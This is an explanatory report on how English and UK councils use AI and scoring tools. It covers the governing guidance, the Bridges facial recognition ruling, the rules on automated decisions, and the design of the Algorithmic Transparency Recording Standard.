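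Councils are outside central government's spending controls, so the Playbook is only advice for them. The devolved governments decide how far the Government Digital Service's work on AI guidance applies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

### How many councils use AI

The best-known figures come from two Local Government Association surveys of English councils. *Local Government State of the Sector AI* (2024) is based on answers from 74 councils early that year. The association repeated the survey between December 2024 and February 2025 for *State of the Sector* (2025), asking heads of IT or other responsible officers about their council's AI use, spending, risks and policies. It invited the original 74 councils to update their answers; 43 did, and it kept the old answers of the other 31. Another 30 councils joined, bringing the total to 104 responses, or 33 per cent of English councils.

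The share of respondents not using or exploring AI at all fell from 15 per cent in 2024 to 5 per cent in 2025. Among those that said they were using or exploring AI, the share that had adopted none of the four types listed in the survey fell from 19 to 11 per cent. Together, the two groups fell from about 31 per cent of all respondents to about 15 per cent.

Use almost certainly grew, but by how much is uncertain. The 31 old answers would understate growth, while councils interested in AI may have been more likely to reply. The association warns against treating the results as representative, and does not appear to have published a 2026 edition. Heriot-Watt University's *AI Readiness of UK LAs 2025* (2025) covered 208 councils, 56 per cent of those in the UK, though readiness for AI is different from use.

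Generative AI was by far the most common type in the second survey, at 83 per cent of the councils using or exploring AI. Predictive AI, which includes tools that forecast what will happen to a person, was at 20 per cent, slightly down from 22. These tools most resemble the scoring systems used on benefit claimants. One council reported building algorithms to predict first-time use of knives and entry to children's residential care. Another was piloting a tool to predict homelessness. The association removed the names of councils and products from the published answers, so residents cannot tell from the survey whether either council is theirs.

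AI governance was improving, but gaps remained. Forty-one per cent of respondents had a specific AI policy, up 13 percentage points, but 16 per cent used none of the listed ways of managing AI risk. Half thought that challenges and claims for redress from residents were a moderate or great risk, yet only 17 per cent were doing anything to reduce it. Among councils paying for AI tools or in the process of buying them, 27 per cent required suppliers to declare their use of AI. The rest could have been using AI without knowing it, in which case their IT heads could not have reported it.

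### What the tools have achieved

*AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026), a University of Birmingham review, examined both the use of AI and its results. It drew on 101 published case studies and interviews with 35 people from 22 organisations, including councils, central government and private firms. The most common uses were note-taking, transcription and translation. Councils also used chatbots, sensors, forecasting tools and a few robots.

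Fenning found little robust quantitative evidence of impact. Tools for notes and transcripts seemed to save staff time, because the output was usually good enough and an officer could check it easily. Financial savings were rarer, because saving an hour of a salaried social worker's time does not reduce the wage bill. They came when a council could cancel an outside contract, such as one for translation. The review found no evidence that AI had affected the number of council jobs.

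Even this cautious picture may be too favourable. Published case studies are likely to over-represent successes, since councils have little reason to write up a chatbot they switched off. Many of the people interviewed also promote or support new technology for a living. Better evaluation would help councils decide what to buy, and Fenning recommends funding it. The review also warns that suppliers may add AI to products that councils already own, in which case councils may have no purchasing decision to which they can apply the Playbook's questions.

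### Sixty councils and a promised baseline

In 2023 the Local Government Association and its partners asked for common AI standards across the public sector, and in April 2026 councils were still asking for something similar. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) held four drop-in sessions on AI ethics and heard from 60 councils (MHCLG Digital, *From engagement to delivery*, July 2026). The councils said there were no clear minimum expectations for all of them to follow. Existing guidance was plentiful but fragmented, and too abstract to help with daily decisions. Ethics was often reduced to data protection and other legal duties, with little attention to how AI affects staff and their behaviour. Many councils also lacked people who could buy, use and oversee the tools.

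These were volunteers, and they made up less than a fifth of English councils, but the complaint about guidance is easy to believe. A council officer could consult the Playbook, the ethics framework, a separate guide for English councils on buying AI responsibly, the London Office of Technology and Innovation's advice on generative AI, and the template policy described in Socitm's *GenAI template background updates and future considerations*. The data protection regulator also planned to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI, as Lepper (2026) reports in *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI*. The existing documents mostly agree with one another, but they do not specify which steps a small district council can safely skip.

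The ministry is responding partly by producing more guidance, this time written with councils. It is paying the Local Government Association to help produce an AI playbook for local government that councils can use to assess their own progress and learn from others. The association will also help develop standard templates that combine data protection, equality and other assessments in one form for any AI tool. Separately, the ministry planned workshops in August and September to find out whether all councils could accept a common baseline, aiming to design a template AI policy.

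The assessment template looks the most useful of these. It would spare councils from repeating work on the same product, and a common form would make their answers comparable. But outsiders could compare them only if councils published the forms, and the ministry has not announced any requirement to do so. Officers might also copy another council's answers. This would be a particular problem for the equality duty, because those answers depend on who lives in the area and how the council will use the tool, so a supplier or neighbouring council cannot provide them.

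None of the three products appears to be finished as of early December 2026. A later post listed on MHCLG Digital's *The Local AI team* page describes the ministry as still working with councils on shared resources for AI policies. As things stand, even a finished baseline would be voluntary. The team writing it is part of a programme that aims to accelerate responsible AI use and cut costs, according to MHCLG's *Use AI to improve local services*, so the team has reason to keep the minimum requirements fairly light. The team is also building Local Transcribe, a transcription tool for councils.

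### Tunbridge Wells writes its own

Some councils have adapted the Playbook themselves. Tunbridge Wells, a borough council in Kent, took the ten principles in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* from the Playbook, as the council acknowledges. The order is the same, and the headings have only small changes, such as "experience" for "expertise". The explanations are much shorter, and the one on openness leaves out the Playbook's encouragement to use the ATRS.

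The rest of the policy is more specific, and in places stricter than the guidance it is based on. AI must not be the sole means of deciding who gets a service, and residents must be able to appeal against any automated or "AI-informed" decision, including one where an official made the final choice after seeing an AI tool's score. This fills the gap in the Playbook's ten principles. The council requires a data protection impact assessment whenever an AI tool processes personal data, although the law requires one only for high-risk uses. It also requires an equality assessment for any system that affects the public or staff, and promises to keep other channels open for people who cannot or do not want to deal with AI.

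The commitments on disclosure are weaker. Tunbridge Wells will publish updates about its key AI systems on its website and mention AI in privacy notices, but it will only "consider" an algorithmic transparency record. The policy is also unclear about whether the council must keep an inventory of AI systems. It makes the IT team responsible for maintaining one, but under the next heading describes it as something the council "may" keep.

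Tunbridge Wells does give the principles a little more force by putting them in its own policy. A resident can do little if a council ignores central government's advice. But if Tunbridge Wells refused an appeal that its policy promises, a resident who knew that AI had played a part could take the refusal to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman as evidence of fault.

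## Binding law: the South Wales Police judgment and the rules on automated decisions

A council can set the AI Playbook aside, but the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010 and data protection law bind public bodies whether an official or a computer does the work. On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal found in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020) that the force had broken all three during a trial of facial recognition. The barrister Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, described the case as the first successful legal challenge to the technology. Much of the court's reasoning applies equally to a council that buys scoring software.

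### The trial in South Wales

South Wales Police used a facial recognition system called AFR Locate at about 50 large public events between May 2017 and April 2019. Cameras on vans or poles filmed everyone who came within range. The software picked out each face, turned its features into numbers and compared them with the faces on a watchlist, which usually held 400 to 800 people. Each comparison produced a similarity score. If the score passed a threshold, an officer looked at the two pictures and decided whether to alert colleagues nearby. Lowering the threshold catches more of the people on the watchlist but also wrongly flags more people who aren't on it.

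The force may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of people who were of no interest to the police. It almost immediately deleted the facial data of anyone who did not match. It announced its plans on social media, put up notices and handed out cards, but the judges accepted that many people probably did not know the cameras had scanned them.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, had been near the van twice. In December 2017 he was in a shopping street where the system produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. In March 2018 he was at a protest outside a defence exhibition. The software correctly recognised a woman there who had made a false bomb report about the event a year earlier, and the police took no action. Bridges was not on a watchlist. Because of the deletions, the force could not check whether it had scanned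 him, so it accepted his account.

Bridges brought a claim in October 2018 with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in the High Court a year later and appealed on five grounds.

| Ground | What Bridges argued | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The rules left the police too much discretion to meet the right to privacy | Succeeded |
| 2 | The two uses were a disproportionate interference with privacy | Failed |
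| 3 | The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Succeeded |
| 4 | The High Court should have ruled on the force's policy for sensitive data | Failed |
| 5 | The force had not met the public sector equality duty | Succeeded |

The fourth ground failed partly because both events took place before the Data Protection Act 2018 came into force, and the police had since revised the policy.

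### Privacy, and rules that people can look up

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the Human Rights Act makes it binding on public bodies. A public body may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and only as far as is proportionate. The first condition means people must be able to find the rules and foresee roughly how officials will apply them. A body's own policies can count as "law", provided it publishes them.

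South Wales Police's policies did not settle who could be put on a watchlist or where the van could go. One document allowed the force to include "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone who interested the police. The passage on locations only described the kinds of event the force had attended so far. Bridges therefore won on this ground without needing to show that any officer had misused the discretion.

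The High Court had been more lenient because the police were still trialling the technology and their policies might improve. The Court of Appeal found that reasoning "a little curious". An interference with privacy needs a proper legal basis even during a trial of new technology. The same applies to a council pilot, because it uses real residents' data.

On the first ground, however, the judges accepted that more intrusive measures need more precise rules, and they considered mass facial scanning much more intrusive than ordinary photography. A council that analyses rent payments it already records would therefore probably need less detailed rules than a police force that scans half a million faces.

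The proportionality argument is also less helpful to residents. The judges thought the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not become weighty just because thousands of other people share it. They left open whether a court should weigh the effect on everyone when somebody challenges a general policy. That question matters for scoring tools, which may slightly harm a great many people.

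### What a data protection impact assessment involves

The police had written a data protection impact assessment that explained how the system worked and discussed Article 8. But they wrongly assumed that their use of the system would comply with Article 8, because the rules on watchlists and locations were too loose. The assessment therefore did not deal properly with the risks those rules created. The ruling shows that a careful assessment does not make up for a defective legal basis, but it gives little guidance on what a good assessment looks like.

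The judgment also concerned a section of the Data Protection Act that applies to law enforcement. Most council work comes under similar requirements in Article 35 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the country's main data protection law. Article 35 requires an assessment before high-risk uses, specifically including large-scale use of sensitive data and extensive profiling that leads to significant decisions.

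Suppose a council wants software to score applications for emergency hardship payments. It would have to:

1. describe which data goes into the tool, what comes out and what officials will do with the result;
2. consider whether it needs the tool and all of that data, or could get the same result with less;
3. assess the risks to applicants, such as an old debt record that pushes somebody in urgent need down the list;
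4. set out how it will reduce those risks, perhaps by letting officers see and correct the data behind a score.

The council must take advice from its data protection officer and, where appropriate, seek the views of applicants or their representatives. If it cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the Information Commission before going live. It must also review the assessment when the risks change, as they might if the supplier retrained the model.

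### The equality duty and the silent supplier

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act, requires public bodies in England, Wales and Scotland to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. It covers characteristics such as race, sex, disability and age. The duty governs how a body reaches a decision but does not require a particular outcome. Northern Ireland has a separate duty.

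South Wales Police had written an equality assessment in April 2017, but it considered only direct discrimination, in which an organisation treats someone worse because of race or sex. Facial recognition can also discriminate indirectly, by making more mistakes with some groups' faces than with others'. Nobody had shown that this software did so, and the High Court had seen little substance in the complaint for that reason. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the purpose of the equality duty is to make public bodies find out whether their software discriminates.

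The police argued that an officer checked every match. The judges held that this "human failsafe" was not enough. People are also bad at recognising strangers, and a force cannot find out whether its software is biased by checking matches one by one.

The police also relied on figures from one of their officers, who had reviewed 290 alerts. He found that 82 per cent of the alerts for women were false, compared with 66 per cent of those for men, though many of the false alerts for women involved two watchlist faces with very common features. About 98 per cent of both the true and the false alerts were for people the officer classed as "white north European". He concluded from this that he had seen no bias.

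His figures could not support that conclusion. Checking whether the software makes more mistakes with one group requires dividing the false alerts for that group by the number of its members who walked past the cameras, and the police had deleted the data that might have given them that number. Only about three of the 208 false alerts were for people outside the officer's white category. That would be slightly more than their share if they made up 1 per cent of the crowd, but far less if they made up 10 per cent. A controlled test with volunteers of known sex and ethnicity would have avoided the problem.

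A manager at the software's supplier told the court that the developers had trained the system on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and on a wide range of ethnicities. But he would not release the details, which he called commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that nobody could rule out bias without those details.

The judges did not decide which expert was right. They accepted that a company might have understandable reasons for secrecy, but held that secrecy "does not enable a public authority to discharge its own, non-delegable, duty". The force had never tried to satisfy itself, either directly or through an independent check, that the software was free of unacceptable bias, and the manager gave a statement only because Bridges had gone to court.

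This is probably the most important part of the judgment for councils, because they buy much of their software. If a supplier will not disclose how a tool performs for different groups, the council can test it, pay someone else to test it, or buy something else, but it cannot simply note the refusal. However, the ruling puts no obligation on the supplier, and a small district council has little bargaining power. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the wider law on similar grounds, finding that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

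The judges also held that the duty is no lighter when a public body is only trialling a technology. If anything, they thought it more important to gather information before or during a trial, while the body can still change its plans.

For the hardship payments tool, the council would first have to consider who applies and how the score might affect them. For example, disabled applicants may have irregular costs that a model could score as a sign of poor budgeting. If the council has no figures on how the tool performs for different groups, it must take reasonable steps to get some, which may include talking to those groups. The people deciding whether to launch the tool must first consider the results with an open mind. The duty continues after launch, so the council must keep monitoring the tool. The council may decide how much weight to give what it learns. It could meet the equality duty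 and still break the Act's separate ban on discrimination if it used a tool that discriminated unlawfully.

### What judicial review can and cannot do

The Bridges case was a judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. The court can cancel a decision, order the body to do something or forbid it to continue. Both sides agreed that a declaration was enough, so the judges only stated how the police had broken the law, in wording the police had proposed. They awarded no damages and did not ban the technology. South Wales Police could continue using facial recognition once it had corrected its rules and assessments. The data protection regulator's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) lists the force among those whose use of the technology it has audited.

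Judicial review is a good way to show that a public body skipped a step, but a poor way to find out whether an algorithm works, because judges do not normally settle disagreements between experts, as Jain's dispute with the supplier showed. A court also does not usually replace the body's decision with its own, so if a resident wins, the council may repeat the decision properly and reach the same result. In England and Wales, a judge must generally refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the mistake.

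Judicial review is also slow and expensive. Bridges waited almost two years for the appeal ruling and had the support of a national organisation. A claimant must normally start promptly, and within three months of the events, which is difficult for somebody who learns about a tool a year later. Challenging the tool's continuing use, as Bridges did in part of his claim, can help with this.

### Decisions with no meaningful human involvement

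Under the South Wales system, an officer had to use their judgement before the police could stop anyone. Data protection law has separate rules for solely automated decisions, which involve no such judgement.

Under the former Article 22 of the UK GDPR, people had a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that had legal or similarly significant effects on them. There were exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that the law required or authorised. A council had to meet one of these exceptions before it could let software refuse a payment on its own.

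The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

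Stricter rules remain for "special category data", which includes information about health, ethnicity and religion. A significant automated decision that relies even partly on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract. Many welfare decisions depend on health information, so the Act relaxes the rules less for decisions about disability payments than for those about residents' parking permits.

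The safeguards apply to every significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Information Commission still publishes its guidance under its old initials, ICO. Its draft *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) requires information about the person's own case, including the factors that contributed to the result, so a general privacy notice is not enough. The organisation must respond to a challenge within a month, or three months if the case is complex. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision.

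All this depends on whether a decision is solely automated, which the Act defines only as having "no meaningful human involvement". Under the Act, organisations must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which cases count. The regulator gives more detail in another draft, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In every case, the person involved should consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and be able to change the outcome before it takes effect. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked cases remain solely automated. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as meaningful involvement either.

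The draft sets no minimum time for a review. Two minutes might be enough for an official to confirm a simple entitlement. But if the official only has time to read the score and click "approve", the decision is probably solely automated, even though an official's name is on it. The regulator wants organisations to record what the reviewer did, which would make such cases easier to spot.

What counts as a decision is less clear. According to the ICO's *What is ADM?*, the rules can cover simple systems as well as AI. But the ICO excludes software that merely applies a rule a person has already set, such as a shop's system that refuses certain payment cards. A website that refuses a travel pass because the applicant is too young may be excluded for the same reason. A spreadsheet that rates tenants on their payment history looks more like an evaluation, and so more like a decision. The ICO also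 lists the awarding of grades as a possible significant effect, which would bring a system like Ofqual's close to being covered by the rules.

Tools that rank cases are harder still to classify. If an official later decides a claim properly, the final decision is not solely automated, but a low score may already have delayed the claim for months. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it. British courts may take that ruling into account but do not have to follow it. The regulator's draft defines a decision broadly enough to support a similar argument.

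None of this guidance is final. The ICO planned to publish the finished version in winter 2026, and its previous guidance remains available until then. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is to follow, under regulations that took effect on 12 May and require the ICO to write one (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). In mid-November the ICO was still describing the code as forthcoming. Courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), so it will carry more weight than ordinary guidance.

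### The person who never finds out

None of these laws requires a council to list its algorithmic tools publicly. The ATRS is government policy, and the UK GDPR does not require anyone to publish an impact assessment. In England, public bodies must publish some information each year on how they meet the equality duty, but they need not publish an assessment of each tool. Public bodies in Scotland and Wales must publish the results of certain equality assessments. The ruling on privacy adds some pressure to publish the rules for more intrusive tools.

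People have a right to learn about solely automated decisions, but this does not help with the many tools that score a case and leave the decision to an official. A privacy notice must explain why a council uses personal data, but it can usually do so without mentioning particular software. Bridges's lawyers argued that people cannot challenge an interference they do not know about. The judges answered that the police had done all they reasonably could to publicise the cameras. That was a fair answer for a marked van in a shopping street, but a tenant gets no such visible sign when her council scores her account.

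Existing law arguably already covers most of the harm these tools do. Bridges won his case without an AI Act to rely on. The ban on discrimination applies to biased scores as it does to biased officials, and data protection law requires accurate data and fair treatment. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can usually appeal to a tribunal, which looks at the entitlement itself, so the claimant can win without knowing that software flagged the claim. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) takes a similar view of online advertising, finding that new AI systems do not create a new set of data protection requirements in that field.

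This is a good argument against the idea that no law governs algorithms, but it is weaker on whether people can use the law. A tribunal can correct one claimant's payment, but a claimant sees only their own case, and bias shows up only across many. Claimants who face extra checks and delays may have no formal decision to appeal against. The Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed that many laws may apply to AI, but called the legal landscape "patchy and confused".

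A regulator can look for problems that individuals cannot see. In March 2026 the ICO was discussing automated decisions with the Department for Work and Pensions and other departments, and promised to publish its conclusions later in the year. However, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that critics had threatened the ICO with legal action, accusing it of ignoring thousands of individual complaints.

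## The transparency standard: how a record is designed and written

The law seldom requires public bodies to disclose tools that only score people, so the public relies heavily on ATRS records. How much the public learns from them depends on the template's questions and how carefully officials answer them.

### What 32 members of the public wanted

In 2021 the Central Digital and Data Office pointed to a few foreign models for the standard: the AI registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki, a New York City report on its agencies' tools, and French and Dutch guidance on what governments should publish. The office asked outside experts in workshops what they wanted to know, then checked whether public bodies already collected that information.

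It also wanted the views of people with no particular interest in algorithms. With the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, it brought in the research company BritainThinks, which ran a study in April and May 2021. BritainThinks recruited 36 people, 32 of whom finished (*Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, 2021). It chose them for their variety of age, background, trust in institutions and familiarity with technology, and paid them for their time. Twelve had recent experience of parking, recruitment or policing, the three settings discussed.

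The participants answered questions on an online forum and met over Zoom in groups of six. They gave their first reactions to one of the three examples. In the second phase, they compared different kinds of information and ways of presenting them. Finally, they worked with the moderators to design a notice for each example and commented on the results.

Hardly anyone knew that the public sector used algorithms, except a few who remembered the 2020 exam grades. People's trust in a tool depended more on its setting than on their attitude to technology. They considered how likely a bad outcome was and how much harm it would do.

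The participants thought all the information should be public, but few expected to read it unless something went wrong. They expected journalists and researchers to study it for them and raise any concerns. A woman over 65 was not very interested in how an algorithm worked, but thought "the fullest information must be readily available for people to look at".

For riskier uses, people most wanted a description of the algorithm, its purpose, and a way to find out more or ask a question, including offline. BritainThinks put these in the first tier. The second tier repeated them and added, in order of importance, data privacy, the datasets, human oversight, risks, impact, commercial information and technical details.

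The ATRS adopted the two tiers but changed the first. BritainThinks had meant it as a notice that reaches the people affected, such as a sign or a letter. In the ATRS, Tier 1 is a summary at the top of a web page, so someone affected still has to know to look for it. BritainThinks had warned that just making information available was unlikely to do much for public knowledge or trust.

A study of 32 people cannot show how common a view is, and BritainThinks cautions against generalising from its figures. Weeks of discussion may also have made disclosure seem more important to the participants than it would to most people. Their lack of interest in reading the information is still fairly convincing, because they had thought about algorithms far more than most people do. The Government Digital Service analysed published records in March 2026 to see whether they increased understanding and trust,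 but its public roadmap gives no results.

### From the first template to version 4

The first version of the standard came out on 29 November 2021. Tier 2 then had five parts, covering the tool's owner, its description, the decision and human oversight, the data, and the risks and impact assessments. Officials tested it with public bodies that included Bristol City Council, the Food Standards Agency, the National Archives and several police forces. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, the first six published records came from central bodies, police forces and regulators. None seems to have come from a council.

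About 100 supplier representatives attended two meetings on the standard. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022) lists the changes that followed in October 2022, including new fields for the model's performance and the quality of its data. Participants in the BritainThinks study had suspected that the public sector could not afford good algorithms and wanted reassurance that the tools worked, but the original template had no separate field for this.

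The revised standard appeared on GOV.UK in January 2023. An update in March 2024 put the fields on models and datasets into separate groups, partly because many public bodies were building different tools on the same commercial models. It also offered the template as a spreadsheet, as the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit explained.

Version 4 followed in May 2025. The Government Digital Service made the prompts clearer and separated development data, which a team uses to build or test a tool, from operational data, which the tool processes in live use. The two are often similar when a council trains a model on its own past cases. But a council that buys a ready-made language model has probably never seen the training data, and its residents have more reason to care about what staff enter into the model and how long the council keeps that information.

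The Public Sector Fraud Authority's *Fraud Risk Assessment Accelerator* shows the weakness of the older layout. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to draft assessments of how people might defraud a government scheme. The authority entered "N/A" for the model's datasets. The data section mostly describes seven guidance documents that the tool consults, and readers have to look elsewhere to learn how the tool handles most of what users upload.

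The record for GOV.UK Chat, the government's chatbot, uses the newer layout. In the section on development data, DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat* describes the roughly 100,000 government web pages that the chatbot searches. The operational section covers users' questions, which the team keeps for 12 months. The software rejects any question in which it detects a phone number, email address or card number. Someone who wants to ask the chatbot about a tax debt can find all this in one record.

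Both layouts will probably remain in use for some time. Under official guidance, teams should move to a new version only if they have another reason to update the record, such as a change to the tool. The fraud authority updated its record in May 2026, after the tool moved into a wider trial, but kept the old layout.

The standard may change further. International experts have reviewed it, and the government was considering their recommendations when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in 2026. Estonia has translated the standard and tried it out.

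### Who runs the tool and why they chose it

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021, last updated for version 4) has one sheet for Tier 1 and eight for Tier 2. Tier 1 has four fields, for the tool's name, a description, a web link and a contact email address. From these, a resident can learn that the tool exists, roughly what it does and whom to ask. Tier 1 has no field for a phone number or postal address, although participants in the BritainThinks study wanted an offline option.

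Tier 2 begins with ownership. The public body names the organisation and team responsible for the tool, and gives the job title of a senior official who is accountable for it. This official should be responsible for how staff use the tool, not only for getting it built.

The public body then names any outside company and gives its company number, its role, how the body bought from it and its access to data. A journalist can use these details to look up the company's accounts, search for contract notices or write a precise freedom of information request. But the template has no field for the price or length of the contract, or for whether the body may inspect the company's model.

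The list of companies may also be incomplete. For GOV.UK Chat, DSIT names only Anthropic as a third party, but the technical sections show that Amazon hosts the system and supplies a second model, which helps the chatbot find relevant pages.

The next fields cover the tool's benefits, the process it replaced and the alternatives the team considered. Readers can use them to work out whether the tool replaced an official's judgement or an old spreadsheet, and whether anyone considered something simpler. An earlier version, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* (2021), made the fields on the old process and the alternatives optional. (Its page is dated December 2021 but includes fields added in October 2022.) Teams should now complete every section, but they can still write "not applicable".

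In the field for benefits, GOV.UK Chat's team reported that people found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing the website, but only comparable to the site's search box. A team could also fill in this field with what it hopes the tool will achieve, and no other field is specifically for results after launch.

### The tool's part in a decision

The section on deployment is usually the most important for someone who wants to challenge a decision. There, the public body explains where the tool fits into its work, what people review, how often staff use the tool, what training they need and how the public can appeal.

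The answers in a record help a reader judge whether an official really makes the decision. Suppose a department reports that software scores 60,000 claims a year and that officials review every score. If a freedom of information request shows that there are ten reviewers, each has to review 6,000 claims a year, or about 27 per working day. That leaves roughly 16 minutes per claim if they do nothing else. The template has no field for the number of reviewers, the time they spend or how often they disagree with the tool.

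*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard v2.1* had a separate field for the information that the tool gave the decision-maker. Teams were also supposed to describe any procedure for recording how far the tool had influenced a decision. The GOV.UK Chat record has no separate field for the information the tool gives, and describes the chatbot's output under how it fits into the wider process. It also has no separate field for the tool's phase, which the fraud authority's record lists as "Beta/Pilot". The limits of the GOV.UK Chat trial, at most 2,000 people for four weeks, appear under scale of use.

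In the appeals field, the public body should describe how someone can ask for a review. This helps people who did not know they could object, but it does not show whether appeals work, because the template has no field for how many people appealed or how many won.

### Accuracy, data and risks

The technical fields cover the system's design, inputs, outputs and maintenance, and then each model inside it. A researcher may be able to find a model's known faults from its name and exact version alone. The maintenance field shows whether anyone plans to test the tool again as conditions change.

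The model performance field is for evidence of how well the tool works. Guidance from the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit suggested measures such as precision and recall, but let each team choose. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the tool was right to flag, and recall is the share of the cases it should find that it does find. If a tool flags 200 benefit claims and 50 of those claims are wrong, its precision is 25 per cent. If there were 100 wrong claims among all those it checked, its recall is 50 per cent. If a department published only the recall, readers could not tell that the tool had also flagged 150 people whose claims were correct.

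The standard has no field specifically for error rates by group. Under the guidance, teams should describe any tests on different groups in the performance field, but a team that has done none can leave this out. An overall error rate can hide a large difference between groups. For example, a tool that wrongly flags 4 per cent of all claimants could wrongly flag 13 per cent of a minority that makes up a tenth of claimants and 3 per cent of everyone else.

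GOV.UK Chat's entry describes in some detail how the team tested the chatbot, including automated scoring, manual checks and attempts to make it misbehave, but it gives no accuracy figure. Its risks section says the current version is "beating industry standards" without naming the standards. The government could have been more specific, as it was in the AI Playbook about an earlier trial.

In the data fields, teams describe what information they use, how complete it is, who can see it and how long they keep it. They should list sensitive details and possible proxies, such as a birthplace that may indicate someone's ethnicity. A reader can see that a tool uses age or address, but the record has no separate field for how much each affects the result.

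The last part of the template covers impact assessments and risks. Readers can see which assessments the body carried out and when, and may be able to tell whether it did them before launch. Links to the full assessments are encouraged but optional. GOV.UK Chat's record lists a data protection impact assessment and two security checks, all completed in September 2025, but doesn't link to or summarise them. The record does not mention an equality assessment.

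The public body also chooses which risks to describe and explains how it plans to reduce them. The guidance suggests several kinds of risk, including problems with the data, the model, how staff use the tool and the resulting decisions. The template has no separate fields for how likely or serious each risk is, or for incidents after launch.

### From a first draft to the archive

The Responsible Tech Adoption Unit advised public bodies to put one person in charge of each record, preferably someone who has time for the work and access to the people who know the tool. A department also has a single contact who keeps track of its tools and co-ordinates the records. In a small council, one officer might have to do both jobs.

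The lead official collects information from the staff who use the tool, the data team and the supplier. Much of it may already exist in impact assessments or contract documents, though the lead should check that it is up to date. If a supplier is worried about trade secrets, the lead can go through the template with them and explain that the questions are fairly general. The guidance does not include a way to compel a supplier that still refuses, so a good contract helps.

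According to the guidance, most teams need about three to five hours to write a record once they have the information. That estimate excludes the time spent finding the facts, chasing the supplier and getting approval. In 2024, the unit invited groups of teams to write their records together, and they had about nine weeks from start to publication.

Before publication, the record may need approval from the legal, data ethics and communications teams, and from senior managers. The guidance advises the press office to prepare for questions because a record may attract media attention. A legal check can prevent mistakes, but press officers may be tempted to make the wording vaguer. A public body can leave out details that would cause harm, for example by helping fraudsters.

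The lead then emails the record to the ATRS team in the Government Digital Service. The team checks that the language is clear and all relevant fields are complete, suggests changes and publishes the final version. It does not assess the tool, and the guidance does not mention checking the answers against other evidence. Publication on GOV.UK therefore does not mean that the government has approved a council's software.

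Teams should start the record while they are designing the tool, but keep it internal until the tool is in use. The guidance is inconsistent about pilots: one passage says the repository will only include records for tools in the "production phase", while two others say pilots belong there too. The repository does include pilots, such as GOV.UK Chat and the fraud authority's tool. Whether pilot records are published matters to residents, because a pilot can affect real cases and is the best time to raise objections.

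The unit recommended reviewing each record every few months after publication. Older versions stay in an archive, as do records of tools no longer in use. But the public body is responsible for reporting that a tool has changed or been retired, and the guidance sets no deadline for this. Residents should therefore check when a record was last updated before relying on it.

### An invented school places tool

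The guidance includes a complete example, written for an earlier version of the template but still useful for most of the current fields. The fictional Y Council allocates about 3,000 secondary school places a year. It has replaced a set of spreadsheets with software from a fictional supplier, AI Tools UK. One model, Z-NET, estimates how long each child would take to get to school. Another, Y-Admissions, uses those estimates and the council's admissions rules to recommend a school for every child.

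The useful answers below are condensed from the guidance. The useless ones are invented for comparison, but a busy official could easily write them.

| Field | Useful answer | Useless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Previous process | Staff relied on complex spreadsheets and on the knowledge of a single employee | The council used a legacy process |
| Human review | The admissions team and schools check the results, officers can override them, and a director approves the final list | There is always a human in the loop |
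| Appeals | Parents have two weeks to appeal, and are likely to win only if the council applied its criteria wrongly | The usual complaints procedure applies |
| Model performance | The supplier tests whether the model works as intended, and the council compares results by sex and religion and counts overrides and successful appeals | The tool performs well and staff monitor it regularly |

The useful answer on appeals gives parents a deadline and a good idea of what to argue. If the council's criteria give priority to siblings, a parent whose child has a sister at the school can point out that the council overlooked her. Arguing that the school would suit the child better is unlikely to work. The useless answer is also true, but parents would have to find all this out somewhere else.

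Under model performance, Y Council uses demographic parity, which compares how often different groups get a school they prefer. It requires a score above 0.85 for both sex and religion, and reconfigures the model if the score is lower. The guidance does not explain the calculation, but a common method is to divide the lower group's success rate by the higher group's. If 90 per cent of girls got a preferred school, the model would pass if 80 per cent of boys did too (a score of 0.89), but fail if only 75 per cent did (0.83).

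This is much better than a promise to monitor the tool, and the council also links to graphs of the results. But the test leaves out disability, even though the council holds data on it, and ethnicity, which is not among the sensitive details the council lists. Ethnicity could still affect the results through children's addresses if some groups live further from popular schools.

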